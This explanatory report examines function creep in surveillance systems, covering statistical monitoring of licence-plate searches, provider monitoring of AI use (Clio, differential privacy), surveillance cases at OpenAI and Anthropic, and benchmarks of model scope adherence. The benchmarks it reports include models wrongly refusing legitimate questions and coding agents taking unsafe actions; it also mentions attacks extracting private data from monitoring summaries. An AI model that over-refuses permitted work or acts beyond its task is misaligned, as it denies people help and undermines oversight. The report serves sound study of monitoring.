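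Both measures are unreliable when there are few searches. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from an unchanged population divided into ten equally common categories. The index still exceeded 0.25 in about 24% of trials with 50 observations, and in less than 1% with 100. Buford's police can't have run many more than 750 searches in 15 months, or about 50 a month, so a monthly index with ten categories could raise a false alarm several times a year. A monthly audit like Missouri's makes sense for reading individual searches, but a small agency should probably calculate its purpose mix over a quarter or longer.

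In a very large system, a serious change may affect too small a share of uses to move the index noticeably. Of the millions of searches in the Danville log, more than 4,000 matched immigration terms. A tenfold rise in their share, from 0.02% to 0.2%, would have added only about 0.004 to the index. When the organisation has explicitly excluded a purpose, it makes more sense to count the searches for that purpose and investigate the first one.

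### Keeping a running total

A quarterly comparison can also be slow. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes a similar delay in German hospitals. Regulators compared annual averages, so up to a year and a half could pass between a failure and any intervention. Hubig and colleagues tested the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which updates a running total after every case.

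To use it for residency checks, the monitor first chooses a tolerated share and an alarm share, here 5% and 25%. Each residency search then adds ln(0.25 / 0.05) = ln 5 = 1.61 to the total. Any other search adds ln(0.75 / 0.95) = −0.24, so it reduces the total slightly. If the total would fall below zero, it stays at zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

Cₜ is the total after search t, and Wₜ is the amount search t adds to it. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which is 5 in this example.

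| Search | Purpose | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residency | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 2 | Stolen car | −0.24 | 1.37 |
| 3 | Residency | +1.61 | 2.98 |
| 4 | Residency | +1.61 | 4.59 |
| 5 | Missing person | −0.24 | 4.36 |
| 6 | Residency | +1.61 | 5.96 |

If half of all searches are for residency, the total rises by an average of 0.69 per search and takes about eight searches, on average, to pass 5. This is slightly more than the seven you get by dividing 5 by 0.69, because the total moves in steps and can't pass 5 without at least four residency searches. At 50 searches a month, Buford's chart would have raised an alarm within about a week of residency checks reaching half of all searches.

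The total resets to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long period of normal use doesn't delay a later alarm. A series of small excesses can also add up to an alarm, even if no single week stands out.

The threshold determines how many false alarms the chart produces. If the true share stays at the tolerated 5%, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once every 2,000 searches. Buford would wait more than three years for one. A department that ran 230,000 searches, as Norfolk did, would have had over 100, so it would need a higher threshold, which would slow detection. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the same trade-off in monitoring surgeons.

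Hubig and colleagues set the threshold by simulation. A department could do the same by generating thousands of simulated years in which the share never exceeds the tolerated level, recording the highest total in each, and choosing a threshold that only 1% of those totals exceed. In small hospitals, most simulated deteriorations caused no alarm during the monitoring period. A police department that runs only ten searches a year would therefore do better to read all ten than to rely on a threshold.

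The calculation treats searches as independent, but police searches often aren't. One officer investigating one family could trigger the alarm by searching for the same car five times in an afternoon. Counting investigations instead of searches would avoid this.

The monitor also has to know which purpose to chart. In January 2025, Buford might not have thought to watch for residency checks. A more general chart would add 1.61 for any search outside the declared purposes. The monitor could then read the searches behind an alarm to identify the new use.

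### When the use was there from the start

These statistics detect change from a baseline, so they cannot detect a wrong use that the baseline already includes. In Mountain View, California, for example, city policy required other Californian police agencies to get permission before accessing its licence plate data. But Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) reports that a statewide search setting had been on since the programme began 17 months earlier. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which reviewed the case for its own city, reports that this led to about 600,000 unauthorised searches by more than 250 agencies.

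A chart of outside agencies might have been nearly flat for those 17 months, because there was no earlier period without them. Comparing the setting with the policy could have revealed the problem on the first day. The baseline therefore has to come from the declared purpose wherever possible, including who may use the system, how far a search may reach and which purposes are excluded.

Comparing an organisation with similar ones can also reveal a problem that was there from the start. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data (2026)*, a paper on suspicious logins, observes that a user's baseline doesn't show whether that user's normal activity is unusual. It suggests subtracting the peer group's median from the user's value, then dividing by 1.4826 times the group's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. Suppose the median share of non-criminal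 searches at similar agencies is 4%, with a median absolute deviation of two percentage points. An agency at 75% would have a very high score of about 24.

Comparison with peers fails if the peers have changed too. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) discusses this problem for credit cards, where fraud can contaminate the group of accounts used for comparison. Similarly, an agency that uses its plate readers to help ICE would look ordinary in a group where most others do the same. An agency's use can also be compared with the system's written purpose, which stays the same when everyone's behaviour changes.

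### Old categories and new labels

A purpose mix may not reveal a new purpose if none of its categories fit. If a department wrote its list before anyone thought of residency checks, officers would have to record them under "Other" or something vague like "investigation". The new purpose might then be missing from the chart or appear only as growth in "Other". A monitor should treat a rise in "Other" as a possible sign of function creep and read a sample of the searches recorded there.

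Du Pisanie and colleagues note that these measures can't distinguish a real shift in a population from a change in measurement. When Flock replaced typed reasons with a menu in December 2025, every agency's recorded mix of purposes probably changed, even if its officers did the same work. One remedy is to classify a few hundred older searches under the new categories and use them as the baseline.

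Relabelling can be harder to spot. After EFF contacted Delhi Township, the police said they would change how they documented residency searches, to improve accountability and avoid confusion. The new records may well be more accurate. But if officers start entering "fraud" instead, the count of residency searches will fall to zero even if the searches continue. A reviewer could check whether fraud searches rose by about the same amount, and whether they concerned parents of pupils.

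Labels can also make a legitimate search look like function creep. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, recorded one search as "Employment Background". Their chief told EFF that the department doesn't use plate readers for employment background checks, and that the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order that had come up during a background check. The chief called the entry a "poor choice of words". One label like this could easily be a mistake, but that explanation would be much less convincing for Buford's 375 searches.

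### Watching updates and settings

A new function usually appears in a vendor's release notes and in the settings before the logs, because nothing is logged until someone uses it. Even then, the mix of recorded purposes may not change. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used Flock's FreeForm search at least hundreds of times to look for people, with descriptions such as "person on skateboard". An officer who searches for a robbery suspect by clothing instead of by car would still record the purpose as robbery. A monitor would need to count searches by type as well as by reason to notice that a system for finding vehicles was also being used to find people.

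Before an update takes effect, someone should read the release notes and compare each new function with the declared purpose. If a function lets users ask a question that the purpose doesn't permit, it should stay off until whoever approved the system approves it too. The monitor can also mark the date of each update on the charts to make it easier to tell whether a later change in use resulted from it.

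Vendors can change settings without announcing it, so release notes aren't enough. In Mountain View, a nationwide search setting was on from August to November 2024. Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) reports that, according to the police chief, the vendor, Flock, turned it on without notifying the department and didn't tell the department when it went off. The police discovered this only after the newspaper requested public records. Only one camera was installed at the time, but the City of Mountain View says several federal agencies, including an air force base in Virginia, accessed its data. Flock hadn't kept the records needed to determine whether those searches returned any plates.

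A department can protect itself by saving a dated copy of its settings every week, along with its own copy of the log, and having software report any change in the settings. If nobody in the department approved a change, an administrator can ask the vendor about it that week, while the records still exist.

The settings page may be incomplete, as Renton discovered when Border Patrol searched its cameras without appearing on its list of sharing partners. A department could test this by asking police in another state to search for one of the department's own cars. If the search returns a sighting from a camera that should be closed to those police, they have access they shouldn't have, even if the settings page doesn't show it.

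## Monitoring the use of general-purpose models

A police department can list what its licence-plate readers do and compare each function with a declared purpose. No such list exists for a general-purpose model, so the main evidence of a new use is the text people send to it and the text they get back.

For a general-purpose model, the provider's usage policy and the customer's contract take the place of the declared purpose. The policy applies to customers in general, and a contract can add to it or relax it for a particular customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, link to the previous version from October 2025, so outsiders can compare the two.

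A usage policy is a weak baseline for detecting function creep because it mostly lists uses forbidden to every customer, rather than the uses a particular customer agreed to. If an employer tells its staff that it will only summarise their survey comments, then searches the comments for likely union organisers, it has clearly departed from the stated purpose. The provider doesn't know what the employer told its staff and may see only a company analysing its own documents. A provider is therefore better placed to notice breaches of its own policy, or a change across thousands of customers, than function creep at one of them.

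### Clio and its successors

Providers have millions of conversations, and reading them all would be impractical and intrusive. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that uses its model Claude to summarise how people use Claude. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper that attacks this kind of system, describes its main stages:

1. A model writes a short description of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
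2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. Clio removes groups with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
4. A model writes a summary of each remaining group.
5. A model scores each summary for privacy, from 1 if it identifies someone to 5 if it contains only general details.

The original system also arranges the groups into broader topics, which makes them easier to browse.

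Suppose users in several hundred conversations ask which survey respondents sound likely to organise a union. Clio might label the group "predicting which employees will unionise", and an analyst would immediately see the problem. It might instead merge these conversations with ordinary survey work under "analysing employee feedback", which would hide the new use.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is good enough to follow common uses, but it is weak evidence that Clio can detect rare ones. If surveillance made up 0.1% of conversations, a system could misclassify all of it and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

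Removing small groups of requests protects users but also hides new uses while they are still rare. With a threshold of 50, an agency's first 30 requests to profile protesters wouldn't appear unless other customers made enough similar requests to reach the threshold. The provider could count requests for prohibited uses separately, with no minimum, but someone could then see the small groups that the threshold was meant to hide.

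*Clio* (2024) acknowledges two remaining privacy risks. Identifying details might survive several stages, especially if the stages fail in the same way, which seems possible when similar models do the redacting and checking. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual.

Later work has tested these protections. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests group summaries for leaks of private details, and *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from them. Any minimum group size protects someone only if the other conversations in the group come from other people. An attacker with enough accounts could write dozens of conversations similar to a target's so that the group reaches the minimum size.

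*Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's layers of precautions with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two collections of conversations that differ in a single conversation, and let M be the process that turns a collection into summaries. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one conversation hardly changes what the summaries are likely to contain, so nobody can learn much about that conversation from them. With ε = 1, for example, no result becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. If the guarantee covers single conversations, it is weaker for people who have many. For someone with 50, the bound on all of them together has 50ε in place of ε.

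Such systems add random noise to their counts, which makes rare uses even harder to detect. If the noise typically moved a count by 20 in either direction, an analyst couldn't tell 12 conversations about tracking protesters from none. Clio and its successors are therefore most useful for measuring changes in common uses, and a provider needs another method to find the first few cases of a prohibited use.

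### How OpenAI found users planning surveillance

Providers also investigate individual accounts, and OpenAI has published several cases that involve surveillance. In February 2025, it reported banning accounts used to write what looked like sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. The operators claimed to have used the tool to send Chinese security forces real-time reports about protests in the West, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*.

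OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two users who asked ChatGPT to help write documents for surveillance tools. One wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The other wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Neither user asked ChatGPT to carry out the surveillance, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any government body had used either tool.

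These users revealed themselves largely by describing their own work. In other cases, language and timing helped identify users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that wrote emails on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy and asked for information about Americans. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes another group that wrote in simplified Chinese and hid its location. These accounts used ChatGPT to edit work reports and help design social media monitoring systems.

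In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operation's own computers. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics. It might never have learned of the operation if the user had edited the reports elsewhere.

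These cases are weak evidence of how many of a provider's customers use its models for surveillance. OpenAI called its October 2025 cases a limited snapshot and said they looked like the work of individual users rather than large-scale adoption by an institution. A more careful user could ask for code to match names in two spreadsheets without mentioning Uyghurs or the police, and the request would look like ordinary office work.

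They also aren't clear examples of function creep, because the users seem to have broken OpenAI's rules from the start. The same is true of the Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks that Anthropic says it shut down. It is harder to decide what a provider should do when an approved customer wants to widen the agreed purpose.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January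 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept similar terms, and the company refused on the 26th.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of each person's life across a whole population. If the contract allowed any lawful use, the department could start to do this without asking Anthropic to amend it. Anthropic also thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

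Fortune (2026) reported that the department said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance. There is a reasonable case for the department's position, because Congress and the courts set limits on the military, and a supplier that prohibits lawful uses adds limits that nobody elected it to set. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

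The department could have had no such plans and still opposed a written exclusion. The two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance", and the department may have objected on principle to giving a supplier a veto. According to Fortune, Anthropic said the department's last compromise wording came with legal language that would allow the department to ignore the safeguards "at will".

The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the restrictions, and also to label the company a "supply chain risk". Amodei pointed out that the government was treating Claude as both essential to national security and a danger. On 3 March, Hegseth formally applied the label. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

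### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The original terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", but only in a way consistent with existing legal authorities. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that these terms did not cover the purchased data that worried Amodei.

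After criticism, the two sides agreed on new wording, although they hadn't formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it on 3 March. The new clauses bar the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. The two clauses OpenAI quoted don't include that promise. The Intercept (2026) said the company's muddled messaging that week had raised more questions about how far it would go for the government.

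The amendment is an improvement because it explicitly covers purchased data, but reviewers could still disagree about what it prohibits. Suppose an analyst searches purchased location records for a foreign agent and the results show where thousands of Americans have been. One reviewer might call that deliberate monitoring, and another an unintended result of a lawful search. Compliance would be easier to check if the clause specified which datasets analysts may load and how many Americans' records a search may return.

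OpenAI also argues that its contract ties permitted uses to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't widen those uses. This would help protect against function creep. The published wording gives a date for the policy on autonomous weapons, but for surveillance it refers to several laws and to "applicable" department directives without specifying which version applies.

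### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had acted illegally. She found that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it and had no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The department could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

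On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

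The rulings concern the government's powers over a supplier, so they don't settle what counts as mass surveillance. But Katsas's reasoning creates a problem for any provider that wants to enforce a purpose limit through the model. If a customer believes a use is authorised, a model that blocks it looks much like one its maker has sabotaged. OpenAI kept a similar power to block uses. It has full discretion over its safety systems and can update the software that checks for prohibited uses. The department accepted that arrangement, so the ability to block a use can't have been its only concern.

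### What a provider can see

A provider can enforce its terms only if it can see enough of what customers do, and how much it can see depends on how they access the model.

| Form of access | What the provider can usually see | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | Account, time, prompts and replies | What the customer does with the replies |
| Zero data retention | Prompts and replies while the model processes them | Patterns that appear only over weeks or months |
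| Classified network | What the customer lets cleared staff and monitoring software reach | Activity outside their access |
| Resale through an integrator | The integrator's account and perhaps its traffic | Who the end customer is and what purpose it declared |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing, once the customer runs the model on its own computers | All use |

Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later reread six months of requests to see how they changed. If the customer agreed, the provider could keep monthly totals by type of use and discard the text.

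OpenAI says that cloud deployment will let it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits when using classified systems. It runs its own checking software and involves staff with security clearances. This is much better than relying on the contract alone. But a prompt may not show whether a dataset came from a data broker or what legal authority covers the task. Secrecy rules could also stop staff from telling the public about a breach they discovered. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke its terms.

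An integrator is a company that builds a model into its own product and sells that product to others. If it sells the same product to a police force and a parking company, the model's provider may see only one account. A contract could require the integrator to report each customer's declared purpose and usage separately.

When a deployer downloads a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) and runs it locally, the deployer's logs may be the only record of how the model is used. The Chinese operation that OpenAI discovered used locally run models as well as ChatGPT, so strict monitoring by one provider may push some users towards systems that no provider can monitor. An auditor would need access to the deployer's computers to check how those systems are used.

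### When safety monitoring becomes a source for the police

A provider that looks for harmful uses has to process private conversations, and its staff sometimes have to read them. Police and courts may then want the same material. The monitoring itself can therefore undergo function creep, and OpenAI's referrals to police show how that might happen.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account for a possible breach of its rules. Human reviewers banned the user but didn't tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that the company might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

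paNOW reported that the banned account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who shot dead eight people, including six children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria some months earlier, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would refer the case. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and further work on the criteria.

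By April, the public description had changed too. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) stated that the company notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The August 2025 version had "may refer" instead of "notify", and "serious physical harm" instead of "harm". Read literally, the new wording means police could learn of more conversations, though perhaps nobody intended that.

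In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, breakdown by country or number of arrests. To show that referrals help, OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The company had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so police must have detained him around 20 June, before the quarter the figure covers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his questions without ChatGPT's replies.

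Anthropic makes referrals too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from the second half of 2026. One user said he had bought a rifle and named Amodei as his target, then told a newspaper he had been joking. A woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and police arrested her. She said she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for calling the police, but doesn't argue that it should have stayed silent.

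Whether OpenAI's practice is function creep is debatable. OpenAI announced the practice, and Canadian ministers pressed the company to do more after Tumbler Ridge, so the change was much more open than Singapore's. Many people would also think it wrong for a company to ignore a credible plan to kill someone. But users had little say in the looser criteria, and some had presumably written private thoughts to ChatGPT before they knew that staff might pass them to the police. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has called companies' duty to disclose risks to the authorities a separate issue that still needs an answer.

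### Government requests for conversations

Police can also ask for data themselves. The table combines OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 with newer figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and payment data | 224 | 620 | 2.8 times |
| Content, such as prompts and replies | 75 | 146 | 1.9 times |
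| Emergency | 10 | 28 | 2.8 times |

In the 2025 period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests. These figures exclude US national security requests, which the law allows OpenAI to report only as a range (0 to 249).

The increase in police requests for ChatGPT conversations doesn't prove that police were using them for new purposes. ChatGPT may have had more users, or police may have learned how to request conversations. Counts by type of offence would be more informative. A shift in requests from murders to minor thefts would be much better evidence of function creep than a higher total.

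### Limits on the monitoring data

The provider should state in writing what its monitoring data is for, as a town should for its cameras. The statement would specify who may read flagged conversations, which risks justify telling the police, and which never do. The system should record a reason each time a reviewer opens a conversation, so that an auditor can check for staff who read more than they need to.

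If a provider keeps only aggregate data, such as monthly totals, it has no conversations to hand over if someone later demands them. Also keeping a list of which accounts belong to each group would remove this protection, because someone could then trace a summary back to its users.

Short retention has a similar effect, but courts can suspend it. In May 2025, a US judge hearing copyright claims by newspapers and authors ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. Deleting text quickly also makes it harder to investigate a gradual change. A provider could delete unflagged conversations within weeks, keep flagged ones until any appeal has ended, and keep totals for years.

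Published referral counts would let outsiders check whether the practice is widening. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country. A useful report would also give the number of conversations that staff reviewed, the kind of risk behind each referral, and how many referrals the police found baseless. It should count self-harm cases referred to police separately. OpenAI ruled out such referrals in August 2025, so any number above zero would mean that it had either broken that limit or made a change it should explain.

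## What the model itself can notice and do

Providers mostly study conversations after they happen. A model processes each request before anyone receives the result, so it could interrupt a new use at the first attempt. But it often has little information beyond the text of the request, and the person asking controls most of that text.

### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | Information the model needs | Cost of a wrong call |
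|---|---|---|
| Ask what the task is for | Signs that the purpose matters, such as personal data about people outside the conversation | A short delay, and careless answers if it asks too often |
| Do only the permitted part | A limit that separates that part from the rest | Incomplete work |
| Decline | A clear exclusion, or strong evidence of serious harm | Someone with a good reason gets no help, or switches to a system with less monitoring |
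| Mark the request for the deployer's review | A channel for doing so, and a rule for when to use it | A reviewer's time, and suspicion of an innocent employee |
| Alert someone outside | Reliable facts, the relevant law, and whether anyone is already dealing with the problem | A false accusation, and private information in a stranger's hands |

Asking users for a reason has the same weakness as Flock's reason field, because they can lie. But a model, unlike a text box, can ask a follow-up question when the answer is just "investigation". The answer also stays in the record for an auditor.

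Flagging a request for review should work well against individual misuse, because the organisation would object if it knew. With function creep, though, the alert may go to the manager who wanted the new use, so the deployer would need to name a recipient who didn't request that use, such as a data-protection officer or a school board member.

Sometimes a model can't detect function creep because the request doesn't show how its output will be used. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring system that gives feedback on ungraded homework with the same system grading a national exam. The exam use is much riskier, but the model could receive identical essays and instructions in both cases.

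### A school assistant in three requests

Suppose a school sets up a language model assistant to help with administration. In September, the deputy head asks it to summarise attendance by class. In November, a counsellor asks it to rank pupils by their risk of dropping out. In February, an attendance officer asks it for a list of the 20 families to visit first, with addresses.

Each request has a good explanation. Schools have to know who is absent, counsellors can't see every pupil, and a visit might reveal that a child is ill or caring for a parent. But together the requests have turned a tool for counting absences into one that helps decide which homes an official visits. A model that receives only the February request can't detect that the work began with class totals.

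Memory across sessions could reveal the change, but only if it covers the whole school, because three different people made the requests. This memory would also create a growing file on pupils and staff, which someone could later want to use for another purpose. The school could limit this risk by keeping only the date and type of each request, such as "ranked individual pupils, 14 November".

Recording the declared purpose in the assistant's standing instructions would work better. They could include these lines: "Attendance totals by class and year, for planning. No scores or rankings of individual pupils. No lists for home visits." The model could then recognise the November request as a departure from that purpose without remembering September. It could offer the counsellor class totals and explain that a ranking needs the school's approval.

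This protection lasts only as long as the instructions do. If an administrator deletes the line about rankings, the model starts the next session with the wider purpose and no record of the narrower one. So the people who write everyday prompts shouldn't be able to edit the purpose statement, and the school should give the model the original version along with any amendments.

### How well models keep to a set task

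Scope adherence is how reliably a model keeps to the task its deployer has set and declines requests outside it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving each model 21 roles, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. The instructions for each role listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, with examples.

They then asked three kinds of question. For each role, 50 questions were within scope and 3,351 were plainly off topic, taken from a standard set of factual multiple-choice questions. The rest were the same off-topic questions, rewritten by another model to look relevant to the role. For example, a chemistry question for the banking assistant might appear in a customer's enquiry.

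The overall score combines A, the percentage of permitted questions answered, with R, the average of the two refusal rates:

Score = 2AR / (A + R)

A model that refused everything or answered everything would score zero. GPT-5 answered 99.1% of permitted questions and refused 98.4% of plain off-topic questions, but only 63.4% of disguised ones. R, the average of the two refusal rates, is therefore 80.9, and the score is 89.0. The table gives English-language results for some of the models.

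| Model | Permitted questions answered | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
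| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

These results are for the models of 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, but the differences are still informative. GPT-4o mini resisted disguised questions well but refused more than a third of legitimate ones, which few schools or banks would tolerate. Claude 3.5 Haiku did far better on disguised questions than on plain ones, so a deployer who tested only one kind would have got a very misleading result.

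Lei and colleagues also tested what happens after a lapse by giving models in a human-resources role a disguised question they were likely to answer, then testing them again. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for disguised questions and from almost 100% to 53% for plain ones. Qwen-3 (30B)'s refusal rate for disguised questions fell less, from 95% to 70%. This matters for function creep because accepting one exception could make a model more likely to accept another in the same conversation.

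Reminding the model to focus on its original instructions can help. Adding a one-sentence reminder after each user's question raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95, but it cut the share of permitted questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 97% to 57%. Deployers who try this should test permitted requests as well as forbidden ones.

Newer results for agents are less encouraging, although they measure something slightly different. *SABER* (2026) tests how safely coding agents act in project workspaces. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best but scored 54.7% on the test's measure of harm, where lower is better, and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%. Models rarely refused before the unsafe action began. Nearly half of the harmful runs came from misunderstanding the task, and about a quarter came from complying with a harmful instruction. Agents that misunderstand ordinary tasks this often might also misunderstand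 limits on what they may be used for.

OffTopicEval is still weak evidence about function creep because it tests requests that are clearly off topic, such as a chemistry question put to a banking assistant. Function creep can involve closely related tasks, such as ranking pupils by risk with a tool meant to summarise their attendance. A model could score 97 and accept the counsellor's request. The test is also built on the assumption that the deployer's instructions are right. If the deployer changes them to serve a new purpose, a model with perfect scope adherence will follow them.

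### Requests to help with surveillance

A model can decline some tasks whatever the deployer's instructions, and researchers have begun to test whether models refuse to help with political repression. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey et al., 2025) contains 585 prompts about 34 countries, covering surveillance, propaganda and political manipulation. Mistral-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, gave harmful answers in up to 98% of attempts in some categories. These were propaganda, political manipulation and historical revisionism, and did not include surveillance.

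A refusal may also cover only part of the work, as when ChatGPT declined to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister but later edited reports that appeared to be about it. Refusing to edit any report that mentions a government's critics would also deny help to journalists and human-rights groups.

A high refusal rate on repressive prompts is hard to interpret without the rate of wrongful refusal on similar legitimate ones. A better test would use pairs of prompts. In one prompt, a health department would match two lists of names to send vaccination reminders, and in the other, a police force would match them to find people who attended a protest. The test should also include each pair with the purposes removed. A model that declined the police request only when the prompt mentioned a protest would catch only users careless enough to state their purpose, and officers learn to be vague,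 as they did with Flock's logs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revision arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules are still defaults that developers and users can change, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

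Some limits are fixed. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) committed to never letting anyone use its models to facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found these red lines unchanged. They would cover a system for tracking an ethnic minority but probably not a school's list of families to visit, so the ordinary defaults matter more for most function creep.

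One of those defaults concerns off-topic requests. OpenAI's 2025 version gives the example of a user who asks a recipe app for sports news. The model should steer the user back to cooking, because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions even though they don't mention sport.

OpenAI also set out how an agent's authority should work on longer tasks. The user and the agent should agree which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. A structured record should list limits such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline, so that the platform can enforce and audit them. Every grant of authority must expire, and any other agents that take on part of the work must keep to the same limits.

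This record resembles a declared purpose that software can check. But it was meant to spare users unpleasant surprises, and the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. A school could therefore authorise the agent to rank its pupils, and the agent would still be within its agreed scope.

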